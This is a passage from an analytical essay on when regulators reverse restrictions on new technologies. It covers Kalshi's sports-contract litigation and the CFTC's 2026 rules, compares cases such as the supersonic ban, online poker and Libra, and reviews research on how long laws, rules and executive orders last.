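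Kalshi has left Utah, and Levy also lists a halt in Nevada and partial halts in Michigan and Washington. Meanwhile the CFTC has been pressing exchanges to ease their geographic restrictions, according to The Defiant's *Kalshi Loses Maryland Sports-Betting Appeal in Split Ruling* (2026). The CFTC can therefore be urging an exchange to stay in a state whose government is telling it to leave.

### New federal rules and the Supreme Court

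The CFTC has responded to its losses by rewriting its rules. On 12 June 2026 it published a proposed replacement for Rule 40.11 (CFTC, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations*, 2026), and on 4 December it approved the final version (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026). This took 175 days, about a third of the time the FAA needed for its small-drone rule.

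The new rule allows most contracts on professional and college sports. According to Sieroty, it bars contracts on player injuries, referees' decisions, fights, school sports and single actions by particular players, as well as casino games such as slots. It takes effect 60 days after publication, so it will not apply before February 2027.

In October the agency had also excluded licensed sportsbooks from the definition of a swap and proposed adding event contracts to it (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*). The exemption answers the worry that Kalshi's theory would outlaw ordinary sportsbooks by treating the same bet on the same game as a swap on Kalshi but not at a sportsbook. That distinction will be awkward to defend as a reading of the statute.

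The new rules undermine some of the court rulings more than others:

| Appeals court | Result | What the CFTC's new rules would change |
|---|---|---|
| Third (New Jersey) | For Kalshi | Little, since they support its reasoning |
| Ninth (Nevada) | For the state | A good deal. The panel said that its reading of Rule 40.11 applied only until the CFTC amended the rule |
| Sixth (Ohio, Tennessee) | For the states | Perhaps the finding that the contracts are not swaps, but not the finding that state law would survive anyway |
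| Fourth (Maryland) | For the state | Hard to say, since the majority had no shared reasoning |

New Jersey asked the Supreme Court on 2 September to review the Third Circuit's ruling. It had waited for other appeals courts to rule because the justices are more likely to take a case when lower courts disagree, according to Finance Magnates' *Federal Courts Now Disagree on Kalshi’s Sports Contracts*. The docket (Supreme Court, *No. 26-299*, 2026) lists outside briefs from the National Football League, the casino industry's trade association, 145 Native American tribes and tribal organisations, and a group of 39 states and the District of Columbia. Gary Gensler, who chaired the CFTC when it banned gaming contracts in 2011 and later ran the SEC's campaign against crypto, also filed a brief, as did Chris Dodd, for whom the Dodd-Frank Act is partly named and whose trade association won the first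 drone exemptions for filmmakers.

Kalshi replied on 7 December that the Supreme Court should wait. It asked the justices to turn down New Jersey's petition, set aside the Sixth and Ninth Circuit rulings, and have those courts reconsider in light of the new rules (Gouker, 2026, *Kalshi Doesn’t Want SCOTUS To Take Case Yet, But Nevada Does*). Nevada won its case but still wants the Supreme Court to settle the matter now, through Crypto.com's petition. If the justices take a case by about mid-January, they could decide it by the summer of 2027. Otherwise the decision would probably come a year later.

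The states seem slightly more likely to win if the Court decides the question soon. They have won three of four appeals, and their argument about what Congress was doing in 2010 is strong. Kalshi's request for delay is sensible for a company that expects each rule the CFTC finishes to strengthen its position.

### Which cause did what

The 2024 court ruling gets more credit for sports contracts than it deserves. Bloomberg Government's *Kalshi's Prediction Contracts Spark Wide-Ranging Legal Battle* correctly notes that these contracts became popular after Kalshi beat the Biden administration's CFTC. But Judge Cobb had ruled that elections are not gaming, and Kalshi's own lawyers had told her that "gaming" meant contracts on games. If she was right about elections, the CFTC had a better reason to block a contract on the Super Bowl. The ruling let Kalshi offer election contracts three and a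 half months before the change of president, but its effect on sports contracts was mostly to show the industry that the agency could lose in court.

Federal policy changed mainly because new officials took over. The CFTC's old leadership had started to review sports contracts and was preparing a stricter rule. The new leadership stopped both, then went to court on the industry's side. If Kamala Harris had won the election, the CFTC would probably have ordered Kalshi to take its sports contracts down in 2025, and a court might well have upheld the order.

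The effect of lobbying is harder to assess. Donald Trump Jr., the president's eldest son, has advised Kalshi since January 2025, but nobody outside the administration can say how much that mattered. The industry's opponents, including casinos, sports leagues and tribes, also know how to lobby. In July, 44 states, among them Republican-run ones such as Utah and Tennessee, told the CFTC in a letter that it lacked the authority to adopt its rule (Ohio Attorney General, 2026). So the CFTC's reversal shows that state opposition has little influence on a federal agency whose leaders have already made up their minds.

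The states' resistance is partly about revenue. Sportsbooks pay the states billions of dollars in tax, according to NPR, and Kalshi competes with them without paying those taxes. Customers traded $18.8 billion of sports contracts in November 2026, slightly more than the $18.1 billion that Americans bet through online sportsbooks, according to a bank analyst's note that Sieroty quotes. The two figures are not quite comparable, because a customer who buys a contract and sells it before the game adds to the volume twice.

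But Utah has no sports betting to tax, and it used the harshest measure of any state. Its officials appear to oppose gambling itself, so they have no reason to settle for a share of the revenue, as New York did over fantasy sports. The sportsbooks may become less hostile to prediction markets. DraftKings, one of the companies that Schneiderman tried to shut down in 2015, now has its own prediction market, which handled $872 million in November.

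The CFTC's change of mind has so far made very little difference in Nevada and Utah because authority is divided, though that division did not cause the change.

### What one agency's reading is worth

CFTC chairman Michael Selig called the proposed rule a "durable, transparent framework", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration unveils new prediction market regulations*. The rule it replaces lasted fifteen years. His successors could repeal the new one only through notice and comment, which gives it some protection.

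The CFTC's proposed definition of "swap" is less durable in court. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told courts to decide for themselves what statutes mean, without deferring to an agency's interpretation. Congress did expressly authorize the CFTC to "further define" the word, and courts take such grants seriously, so the definition may get more respect than the agency's lawyers' arguments have. But that authority doesn't let the agency rewrite the term. Even a valid definition would leave open whether federal law displaces state gambling law, and in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Court declined to defer to an agency's view that its own rules displaced state law.

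The agency's permission has still been very valuable to Kalshi because it gave the company nearly two years to sign up customers while the courts worked out the law. Investors recently valued Kalshi at $40 billion, according to Raymond. Sports fell from 91 percent of its trading volume at the start of 2026 to 58 percent in November, so if Kalshi loses the sports business, it will lose a smaller share of its trading than it would have a year earlier.

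The time may turn out to be expensive, though. The CFTC can promise not to punish Kalshi, but it cannot cancel what Kalshi owes to anyone else. California and New York are both pursuing cases that could end in large penalties, according to Gouker, and the penalties could cover the months when Kalshi was relying on the CFTC. In Virginia, Uber and Lyft had to settle only with the state that had fined them. A company that defies many states because one federal agency allows it to operate has to settle with each state separately, unless the Supreme Court decides that the states never had authority over it.

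## Restrictions that held and permissions that were withdrawn

People write about crypto, ridesharing, drones and betting because regulators backed down over them, or seemed to. This selection effect means the cases can't show how often regulators back down. For every letter like Virginia's, there may be dozens that companies obeyed and nobody wrote about.

The same effect can mislead people about causes. Suppose that regulators act against 100 new products and later relent on five. Four of the five winning companies hired lobbyists, and so did 76 of the 95 losers, which is 80 percent of each group. Lobbying made no difference here, but someone who studies only the winners may conclude that it works, because they won't see that the losers hired lobbyists just as often.

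*How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) gives a real example. Several scholars had studied fast-growing countries such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil, noticed that their governments kept unions weak, and concluded that controlling workers helps an economy grow. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on how harshly they treated labour and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. Among seven East Asian countries, the scores accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth. When she added the rest of the developing world, the figure fell to 7 percent and the slope was slightly negative.

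Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, replied that selecting only the successes usually makes a real cause look weaker instead. In their illustration, the estimated effect of a cause fell from 0.77 to 0.18 once they kept only the cases with high outcomes. A case with little of the main cause enters such a sample only if something else raised its outcome. Comparing only reversals may hide causes in the same way. Virginia changed course without an election, and the SEC dropped its lawsuits without a decisive defeat in court, so each cause looks unnecessary.

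Collier and Mahoney add that even detailed study of single cases does not solve the problem. Comparing more cases can also mislead if the added cases work differently from the original ones. Collier and Mahoney suspected that this explained part of Geddes's result.

The useful comparisons are technologies that officials stopped for years even though somebody badly wanted to sell or use them. These are harder to find than reversals. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) argues that people underestimate how often societies hold back a technology, because the ones nobody built are mostly forgotten. Its examples include weather weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and most of the world's nuclear weapons programmes. But in most of these cases governments abandoned their own projects, and a list of abandoned technologies is as hand-picked as a list of reversals.

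### Supersonic flight over land

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a sonic boom, a crack like thunder. In 1964 the US government flew military jets over Oklahoma City to find out whether people could get used to sonic booms. The jets produced more than 1,200 booms in six months, and about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with them. In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special authorisation. *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026) attributes the ban to public opinion surveys about noise.

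According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the agency objected in 1973 to sonic booms, not to speed. Researchers could not identify an acceptable level of boom, and nobody could reliably monitor or control booms. The agency therefore banned supersonic flight altogether, but said that aircraft might one day fly at supersonic speeds without a boom reaching the ground.

The ban on civil supersonic flight over land survived all seven changes of party in the White House between 1973 and 2024. The FAA asked for information about future supersonic aircraft in 1986, proposed noise limits for them in 1990, and withdrew the proposal in 1994 because it wanted more research. In 2018 Congress told the agency to take the lead on supersonic rules. Its first step was a 2021 rule that simplified applications for test flights.

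New officials did not lift the ban because almost nobody was asking them to. Congress had stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, and the British-French Concorde served a few wealthy passengers on ocean routes. No company had thousands of American customers it could rally against the ban, while everybody under a flight path would have heard the sonic booms. In 2026, the FAA estimated that repeal would save operators and the agency only about $2.4 million in processing applications, which suggests that few operators had been applying.

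In January 2025 Boom Supersonic, a Colorado start-up, flew a test aircraft past the speed of sound without an audible boom on the ground. At modest supersonic speeds and high altitudes, the warmer air below can bend the shock wave back upward before it reaches the ground. On 6 June 2025 Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban. Almost thirteen months later, the agency proposed to allow any flight whose boom adds no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot to the air pressure at the surface, compared with about 2 for Concorde.

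Comments on the proposed rule closed on 17 August 2026, and it was still pending later that month, according to DLA Piper (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* notes that a supersonic bill is also before Congress and that the president's order calls for final noise standards by June 2027. Lifting the ban is taking years, even with the president's support and an aircraft that seems to solve the original problem. The change would also be a limited reversal, since the FAA would still keep booms from reaching the ground.

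### Online poker

The supersonic ban lasted partly because the industry was weak. Online poker companies lost despite having money, lobbyists and millions of American players.

On 15 April 2011 federal prosecutors charged eleven people, including the founders of PokerStars, Full Tilt Poker and Absolute Poker. The charges relied partly on the 2006 payments law that exempted fantasy sports. Prosecutors alleged that the companies had disguised players' deposits as payments to non-existent online shops selling goods such as jewellery and golf balls. When banks detected this, two of the companies allegedly turned to small, struggling banks. One in Utah agreed to process poker payments in return for a $10 million investment. The government sought at least $3 billion, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Charges Principals of Three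 Largest Internet Poker Companies* (2011). A court froze about 76 bank accounts in 14 countries, and the government seized five of the companies' web addresses.

The Las Vegas Sun (2011) remarked the same day that PokerStars had been wining and dining lawmakers to get web poker legalised. That influence did little to help against an indictment, and the companies could not rally their customers as Uber did because the seizures had cut off the game. The Justice Department soon let PokerStars and Full Tilt use their web addresses again to return American players' money, but barred new deposits. Players now mainly wanted their money back, which Full Tilt turned out not to have.

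On 23 December 2011, eight months after the charges, the department released an opinion that the Wire Act, a 1961 law against betting by phone or telegraph, covers only sports betting. This appeared to be a reversal, since the department had long contended that the act banned all internet gambling, including poker (National Law Review, *New DOJ Wire Act Opinion Paves Way to Legal Online Poker*, 2011).

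The Justice Department's *Whether the Wire Act Applies to Non-Sports Gambling* (2011) had little to do with the poker companies, though it looks like a rapid reversal. It answered a question that New York and Illinois, which wanted to sell lottery tickets online, had asked in 2009, long before the indictment. The prosecution also rested on other laws, and it went ahead. PokerStars settled in July 2012 for $731 million. The following month, a Brooklyn judge ruled in a separate case that poker was mainly a game of skill and so fell outside the federal law on gambling businesses. An appeals court reversed that ruling a year later.

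The opinion let states license poker, and Nevada, Delaware and New Jersey began doing so in 2013. New Jersey then put PokerStars' application on hold for two years because its founder still faced charges. In April 2026, almost fifteen years after the indictment, Michigan allowed FanDuel to offer poker under the PokerStars brand to players in three states, according to the Michigan Gaming Control Board's *MGCB greenlights FanDuel for multi-state poker with Michigan players* (2026).

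Six states have now agreed to let their poker players compete against each other, according to the Michigan Gaming Control Board's *MGCB authorizes DraftKings to launch multi-state poker in Michigan* (2026). Even fewer offer online poker. The Center for Gaming Research's *United States Online Gaming* (2026) lists West Virginia, one of the six, as offering only slots and table games, and Delaware as having offered poker "previously".

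The department later withdrew the 2011 opinion too. In January 2019, under Trump, it published a new one saying that most of the Wire Act covers all gambling. New Hampshire's lottery sued, and in January 2021 a federal appeals court held that the act covers only sports betting. Such an opinion is about as easy to withdraw as guidance, but by 2019 states had built lotteries and poker sites on the 2011 reading, so there were parties with the money and legal standing to defend it.

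### Facebook's Libra

In June 2019 Facebook announced Libra, a digital currency backed by a reserve of ordinary money and government debt. Its 27 partners included Visa, PayPal, Uber, Lyft and Coinbase. Few industry groups have had more money, and Facebook had more than two billion users.

Officials objected within weeks. They worried that a private currency could weaken central banks and help money launderers, and after Facebook's privacy scandals many of them did not want the company to handle payments. House Democrats asked Facebook to stop work in early July, and Trump attacked Libra on Twitter a few days later. In October two Democratic senators, Brian Schatz and Sherrod Brown, wrote to Visa, Mastercard and Stripe, warning that companies that took part could expect closer scrutiny of all their payments business. All three left the project within days.

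Facebook and its remaining partners scaled the plan down and renamed it Diem. In January 2022 they sold its assets to Silvergate, a small California bank, after concluding from talks with federal regulators that the project could not go ahead. Biden had replaced Trump a year earlier, but his officials were as wary as Trump's had been.

No authority ever fined or sued Libra, which made the restriction stronger because there was no enforcement action to reverse or for a court to review. Uber could break the law in Virginia and argue about it afterwards, but a currency needs banks and payment companies, and these could lose the licences for their other business. Facebook's two billion users did not help either, because none had ever used Libra and so none missed it.

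Congress was still somewhat suspicious of Facebook when it legalised stablecoins through the GENIUS Act in 2025. The act requires large listed companies whose main business is not finance to get unanimous approval from a committee of senior officials before issuing a stablecoin.

### Infecting volunteers to test vaccines

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine without waiting for people to catch the disease. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists these trials among technologies that people held back from despite strong incentives. It dates the restraint to 1974, when Congress passed the law behind today's ethics boards for research on people. Congress acted after reporters revealed that government doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

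Challenge trials are the weakest of the four comparisons because they are not banned. Researchers have run them for flu, malaria and cholera. AI Impacts thinks review boards slow research because people will blame them if a volunteer dies, but hardly anyone will if a vaccine arrives late. Korzekwa's summary of the group's case studies, *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023), puts challenge trials alongside nuclear power and geoengineering.

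AI Impacts estimates that the restraint on challenge trials led to 100,000 to a million deaths during the Covid pandemic and cost at least a trillion dollars. Those figures seem too high. Ordinary trials took only about four months to show that the first Covid vaccines worked. Britain approved a challenge study in February 2021, but by the time researchers infected the first volunteers, regulators had authorised several vaccines. Preparing a safe dose of the virus takes time whatever the ethics boards decide.

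The challenge trials help to explain when divided authority favours a new technology. Having several authorities helps a company that can start with permission from any one of them, but hurts a company that needs permission from all of them. Fantasy sports companies needed only one legislature's approval to operate in a state. A challenge trial usually needs approval from a regulator, an ethics board, a hospital and a sponsor, and any of them can stop it. Libra had the same difficulty.

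### China's campaign against its platforms

Political turnover predicts reversals poorly in these comparisons, since new presidents left both the supersonic ban and the pressure on Libra in place. China's policy, by contrast, changed quickly twice under the same leader.

On 21 October 2020 China's securities regulator gave its final approval for Ant Group, the payments company founded by Jack Ma, to sell shares. The sale would have raised about $34 billion, the most of any share sale in history. On 24 October Ma criticised financial regulators in a speech. On 3 November, thirteen days after the approval and two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the listing.

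The campaign spread quickly. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba, the online retailer that Ma also founded, 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market power. In July the internet regulator ordered app stores to remove Didi, the Chinese ride-hailing company, days after it sold shares in New York. The same month the government banned companies from making a profit by tutoring children in core school subjects. In August it limited children to three hours of online games a week.

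The easing began in March 2022, after the share prices of Chinese technology companies collapsed. A senior government committee promised to finish the campaign soon and to be more careful about the effect on markets. In April officials approved new video games for the first time in almost nine months. Regulators let Didi register new users again in January 2023, after a fine of about 8 billion yuan and a year and a half out of app stores. The easing did not revive Ant's listing, and the limits on tutoring and children's gaming stayed, so officials relaxed the pressure on the companies more than they relaxed the rules.

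Xi Jinping led the country throughout, so an abrupt change in either direction does not require a new leader. The leadership's priorities changed as growth slowed and investors became fearful. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang's argument that the government also used the campaign to push big technology companies toward AI, driverless cars and other core technologies. If she is right, the government eased off partly because it was getting what it wanted.

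An American president who changes his mind about a technology must deal with courts, commissioners with fixed terms, and notice-and-comment rulemaking, so big changes tend to wait for an election. Chinese leaders face much weaker versions of these checks, so the case doesn't refute the argument from turnover in the United States. It would be safer to say that enforcement changes when the people who control the regulator want something different, and that American elections are the most common way this happens.

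### Comparing the cases

Visible harm did not prevent a regulatory reversal in crypto. The exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 owing its customers about $8 billion, but the SEC dropped most of its registration lawsuits against other crypto companies just over two years later.

| Case | Outcome | New officials | Organised industry | Many users | Court loss for the regulator | Another authority willing to permit | Visible harm |
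|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto exchanges (SEC) | Reversed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial | No | Yes, at FTX |
| Ridesharing (Virginia) | Reversed | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Little |
| Fantasy sports (New York) | Reversed | No | Yes | Yes | No | Legislature | Little |
| Election contracts (CFTC) | Reversed | Yes | Yes | Some | Yes | No | Little |
| Commercial drones (FAA) | Opened slowly | No | Yes | Few | Brief | Congress | Little |
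| Supersonic flight | Held | Yes, often | Weak | No | No | No | Yes |
| Online poker | Held for years, then opened by some states | No | Yes | Yes | Brief | Some states | Yes |
| Libra | Held | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Feared |
| Challenge trials | Mostly held | Yes | Weak | No | No | Britain | Yes, long ago |
| Chinese platforms | Tightened, then eased | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Some |

Organised industry was present in every reversal, but also in poker and Libra, where the restrictions held. Its absence may be a decent sign that a restriction will last, but its presence does little to predict a reversal. New officials arrived in two of the four reversals and in three of the four restrictions that held, so turnover alone doesn't predict the outcome either.

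Whether a restriction lasts depends less on how much harm a technology does than on who suffers it. Sonic booms bother people who will never buy a ticket and so have no reason to put up with the noise. FTX's victims were crypto customers, and many other crypto customers still wanted to trade.

The most promising factor, which the usual list of causes leaves out, is whether the service kept running during the dispute. Coinbase, Uber and Lyft never stopped, and Kalshi kept selling election contracts while the CFTC appealed. By contrast, the poker indictment shut the sites immediately, and Utah's felony charges against Kalshi had the same effect. Libra and supersonic passenger flights over the US mainland never started, so people had no service to miss. Fantasy sports fit less well, since the companies stopped taking paid entries in New York for over four months and still won.

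This pattern warrants caution for two reasons. Officials who are determined to stop something choose measures that do stop it, so the shutdown may reflect their determination rather than explain why the restriction held. The pattern also comes from these ten cases, so they cannot be used to test it.

Ten cases cannot support much more than this. Six present-or-absent causes can combine in 64 ways, so most combinations never appear among the ten, and several of the table's entries are judgements made with the outcome already known. Nine of the cases are mainly American. The restrictions that held were included because they held, so the table's rough balance between reversals and survivals does not show how often either happens. The supersonic ban may not last another year.

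A reliable estimate of how often regulators reverse themselves would require a list of cases chosen without regard to outcome, such as every cease-and-desist letter that American states sent to ridesharing companies between 2012 and 2015, including those that worked. Even that estimate would cover only one technology in one country over four years.

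## How long rules last, and how that is measured

Political scientists have compiled similar lists for American laws, spending programmes and executive orders. None is about technology rules, so the findings carry over only loosely, but they are a much better guide to how often governments undo their own work than ten hand-picked cases. The lists don't all measure the same thing, because a rule can end in several ways.

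### A rule can outlive its enforcement

A rule's durability is how long it stays in force and officials keep enforcing it. It differs from strictness, which is how much the rule demands, from compliance, which is how many people obey it, and from how hard officials enforce the rule at any given moment.

The American national speed limit shows why a law's strictness, enforcement and duration need separate terms. In January 1974, during the oil crisis, Congress threatened to withhold road money from any state that allowed driving above 55 miles an hour. The limit was strict, since many rural highways had allowed 70 or more. Drivers widely ignored it, and some western states barely enforced it. In Montana a speeding driver typically paid a $5 fine for wasting fuel. Congress let states raise the limit to 65 on rural interstates in 1987 and repealed it in November 1995. The law lasted almost 22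 years, but it had little effect in Montana for most of that time.

Researchers usually measure how long a rule's text stays on the books, because legislatures record repeals and nobody publishes a list of rules that officials have stopped enforcing. This measure makes rules look more durable than they are. Anyone counting repeals would count the TikTok ban as a surviving rule, although the president suspended its enforcement almost at once.

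Counting repeals takes care. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) compiled 409 measures on online misinformation worldwide and classed 85 of them as no longer in use. Of those 85, 34 were bills that never became law and 17 were reports with no legal force. That leaves 34 measures that governments repealed, withdrew or replaced, or that courts struck down, compared with 282 still operating. Sixteen of those 34 measures were temporary Covid measures, so at most 18 could reflect a government changing its mind. The paper also notes that some health misinformation laws remain valid although authorities do not actively enforce them. And 184 of the 409 measures date from 2023 to 2025, so governments have had little time to repeal them.

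### The hazard rate

The hazard rate deals with the problem of young rules. It is the probability that a rule still in force at the start of a period ends during it. For example, if the rate were a constant 10 percent a year, 90 of 100 rules would survive the first year, 81 the second, 73 the third and 66 the fourth.

Nobody yet knows how long a law that Congress passed in 2024 and has kept since will last. Averaging only the lifespans of laws that have ended would leave it out and make laws look too short-lived, while treating it as permanent would make them look too long-lived. Survival analysis, which epidemiologists use to study how long patients live after a treatment, avoids both errors by counting the law in its hazard calculation as having survived two years of risk. The political scientists Jordan Ragusa and Nate Birkhead applied this method to major repeals between 1877 and 2012,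 as LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* describes.

### What happened to American laws and programmes

In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) tested the old belief that government programmes never die. They followed all 2,059 federal programmes created between 1971 and 2003, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, and found that Congress often restructured or ended them. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, the political scientist Eric Patashnik summarised the result as a 4 to 5 percent chance of mutating or dying in each of a programme's first ten years. At that rate, 60 to 66 percent of programmes would get through their first decade untouched.

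Berry and colleagues expected programmes to be most likely to be ended or cut by a Congress whose party make-up differed greatly from that of the Congress that created them. Their data supported this. Programmes were changed or ended at a higher rate when control of Congress switched parties, and endings spiked in the first year of the Reagan administration. These are mostly spending programmes, however, and a programme that merges with another may serve the same people as before. A ban on a technology could easily have a different hazard rate.

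Complete repeal is harder. Ragusa reports in *Undoing Past Policies* that he and Birkhead sorted every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years into five types and found that repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber. A lawmaker drafting a new law can win votes by adding things colleagues want, but a repeal gives those colleagues only a choice between the law and whatever came before it. The people who benefit from the law also fight to keep it, and the party that passed it does not want to give its rivals a win.

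According to Ragusa, successful repeals usually come from a cohesive majority that has recently returned to power after a long absence. The Republicans who took Congress in 1995 met both conditions, and within five years they had repealed the national speed limit, the main federal welfare programme and the Glass-Steagall Act, which had separated ordinary banking from investment banking. One party controlling both Congress and the White House is only a weak predictor of repeal. Repeal is most likely in a law's first ten years.

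Before the new Congress met in January 2025, Ragusa used this to forecast that two Biden-era laws, the CHIPS Act (subsidies for semiconductor factories) and the Inflation Reduction Act (mostly tax credits for clean energy), had a good chance of surviving because Republican districts were receiving much of the money. He was right about CHIPS. The budget law Trump signed in July 2025 raised the tax credit for chip factories from 25 to 35 percent. But the same law ended many of the clean-energy credits years early, including those for electric cars, and only two House Republicans voted against it. The Inflation Reduction Act has not been repealed, so a list of repeals would again miss these cuts. Ragusa had warned that Congress can undo a law by amending or defunding it.

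In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) used amendments to study how durable laws are. They found that significant laws were less durable if Congress had passed them when different parties controlled the government, or when the House and Senate disagreed strongly. One likely reason is that laws passed under these conditions need a broad coalition, which has to leave difficult questions vague to stay together, while a unified majority can write the law it wants and protect it. Zilis found that the same two conditions make a law more likely to end up in the courts, which fits this explanation. But an amendment can strengthen a law, so "less durable" here means only that a law is less likely to stay as written.

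When the House and Senate disagree while writing a law, the law is more likely to need fixing. But LegBranch reports that later repeals are less likely when the chambers are far apart, presumably because they can't agree on what to undo.

### Why one yearly rate can mislead

If rules are more likely to end after a change of party, a single annual rate doesn't show when the risk is highest, which is what a company most needs to know. For example, a hypothetical rule might have a 2 percent chance of ending in an ordinary year and a 40 percent chance in the year after a change of party.

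| Situation over four years | Calculation | Chance that the rule survives |
|---|---|---|
| Same 10 percent risk every year | 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 | 66 percent |
| 2 percent risk, no change of party | 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 | 92 percent |
| 2 percent risk, one change of party | 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.60 | 56 percent |
| Even odds of a change of party | Average of 92 and 56 percent | 74 percent |

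A steady risk of about 7 percent a year would also give a rule a 74 percent chance of lasting four years, so the four-year figure alone doesn't show whether the risk is steady or concentrated around an election. The two cases call for different behaviour because a company facing a steady risk learns a little every year about whether the rule will last, while one facing an election learns almost nothing until the vote and then nearly everything at once.

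The 40 percent figure is an average over very different transitions. Biden's appointees at the SEC continued the Ripple lawsuit that Trump's appointees had started, but four years later Trump's new appointees dropped the Coinbase case within weeks. The right figure is probably well above 40 percent for a rule that a candidate has promised to end, and may be close to 2 percent for one that neither party cares about.

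### How each kind of rule ends

Some real policies have followed this pattern closely. In April 1992, the first President Bush required federal contractors to tell workers that they did not have to join a union. Clinton reversed the policy in February 1993, the second President Bush restored it in February 2001, and Obama reversed it again in January 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*. Each change came within weeks of a new party taking the White House, and the policy stayed the same in between. The research service presumably chose this example because the policy changed so regularly with the party in power.

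Presidents have never revoked about three-quarters of executive orders. *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower, 2017) criticized scholars for largely ignoring how easily a later administration can change an order. Many of the orders still in place no longer matter. In 1986 Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once, roughly a fifth of all the revocations that researchers had recorded, and the White House described them as obsolete or inactive. A revocation therefore doesn't prove that policy changed, and an order that was never revoked may no longer be followed.

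Guidance can end even faster. On 23 January 2025, three days after Biden left office, the SEC's staff withdrew the guidance on holding crypto that he had saved with a veto.

An agency rule's risk of reversal depends on its age. Congress can overturn new rules under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. An agency must send each new rule to Congress, and members have 60 days, not counting long recesses, to introduce a resolution against it. On the Senate's fast track the resolution needs only a simple majority, but the president must sign it. A president will almost always veto a resolution against a rule from his own administration, so the Act mainly matters after the presidency changes party. A rule that arrives too late in one Congress gets a fresh review period in the next, so in practice a new president and Congress can cancel rules that reached Congress after roughly the previous summer.

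Before 2017 Congress had used the Act only once, in March 2001, to cancel a four-month-old rule on workplace injuries. It then cancelled the fourteen Obama-era rules, three Trump-era rules in 2021, and more than a dozen Biden-era rules in 2025. One of the 2021 resolutions restored limits on methane from oil and gas sites by cancelling the rule that had dropped them, so the Act can bring back restrictions as well as remove them.

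After the review period, an agency that wants to repeal a rule must go through notice and comment again, and courts check its reasons. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. Two years later the Supreme Court held in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* that the agency had not explained why it did not simply require airbags, and the Transportation Department issued a new version of the requirement in 1984. Courts sometimes extend this protection to informal policies. A 2012 memo created a programme that shielded from deportation people brought to the country illegally as children. In 2020 the Supreme Court stopped the Trump administration from ending it because officials had not properly considered the people who had come to rely on it.

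| Instrument | How it usually ends | Example | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | A president of the other party revokes it | Clinton's order on union notices | 8 years |
| Guidance | The agency withdraws it | SEC guidance on holding crypto | Under 3 years |
| New agency rule | Congress cancels it after a change of party | Workplace-injury rule of 2000 | 4 months |
| Older agency rule | The agency replaces it through notice and comment | CFTC's ban on gaming contracts | 15 years |
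| Statute | Congress amends it, and occasionally repeals it | National speed limit | Almost 22 years |
| Constitutional ruling | The Supreme Court overrules itself | *Roe v. Wade* on abortion | 49 years |

These examples show the ways rules end, not how long rules typically last. An average for each row would need data on all rules of that kind, including those still in force.

### Does the form of a rule decide how long it lasts?

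Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Between Niti and Nyaya* that, in AI policy, "the form of an instrument decides how long a protection lasts". They base this on a short comparison of cases in the United States, the European Union and Canada, in a paper mainly about how North Carolina governs its own AI systems.

The main example is American. In December 2020 the federal government required its agencies to list the AI systems they use, and this requirement outlasted two changes of the party in the White House. A 2024 memorandum added rules to protect people affected by those systems, including notice that an agency was using AI and a right to opt out. The memorandum that replaced it in April 2025 removed the notice and the opt-out. Gaikwad and colleagues contrast these revocable protections with the European Union's, which are set in legislation and which they call durable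 and slow.

The evidence that a rule's legal form determines how long it lasts has several problems. The replacement for the 2024 memorandum kept its provisions for human oversight and appeals but not all of its other protections, a difference that legal form cannot explain. The European duties for one large group of AI systems remain in law, but legislators have postponed them to December 2027, so the statute has lasted without those duties taking effect. Canada's main example of a failed statute was a bill that lapsed in January 2025 before becoming law, so it cannot show how long laws last.

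The long-lived lists of AI systems began with an executive order, but in December 2022 Congress passed the Advancing American AI Act, which required them for five years. Because the 2025 memorandum could not have abolished the lists, their survival supports the claim about legal form better than the paper's own description does, and it is not a counterexample to the idea that executive action is fragile.

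It is hard to tell how much a rule's legal form affects how long it lasts, because officials do not choose the form at random. A policy that both parties like can become a statute, while one that could never get through Congress is issued as an order or a memo. The policy with support from both parties would probably have lasted longer in any form. Separating the effect of form from the effect of political support would require similar policies with similar support in different forms, and a handful of cases can't provide that. The form clearly affects how quickly hostile officials can reverse a rule, but it probably has less effect on whether they want to.

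Giving one legal form extra protection can also lead agencies to use another. Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that rulemaking has become so slow and legally risky that agencies increasingly rely on guidance and informal enforcement instead. Dickinson opposes most new laws aimed at particular technologies, so he has a stake in the argument, but this part of it fits the SEC's choice to bring lawsuits rather than write a crypto rule.

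### Rules that create their own defenders

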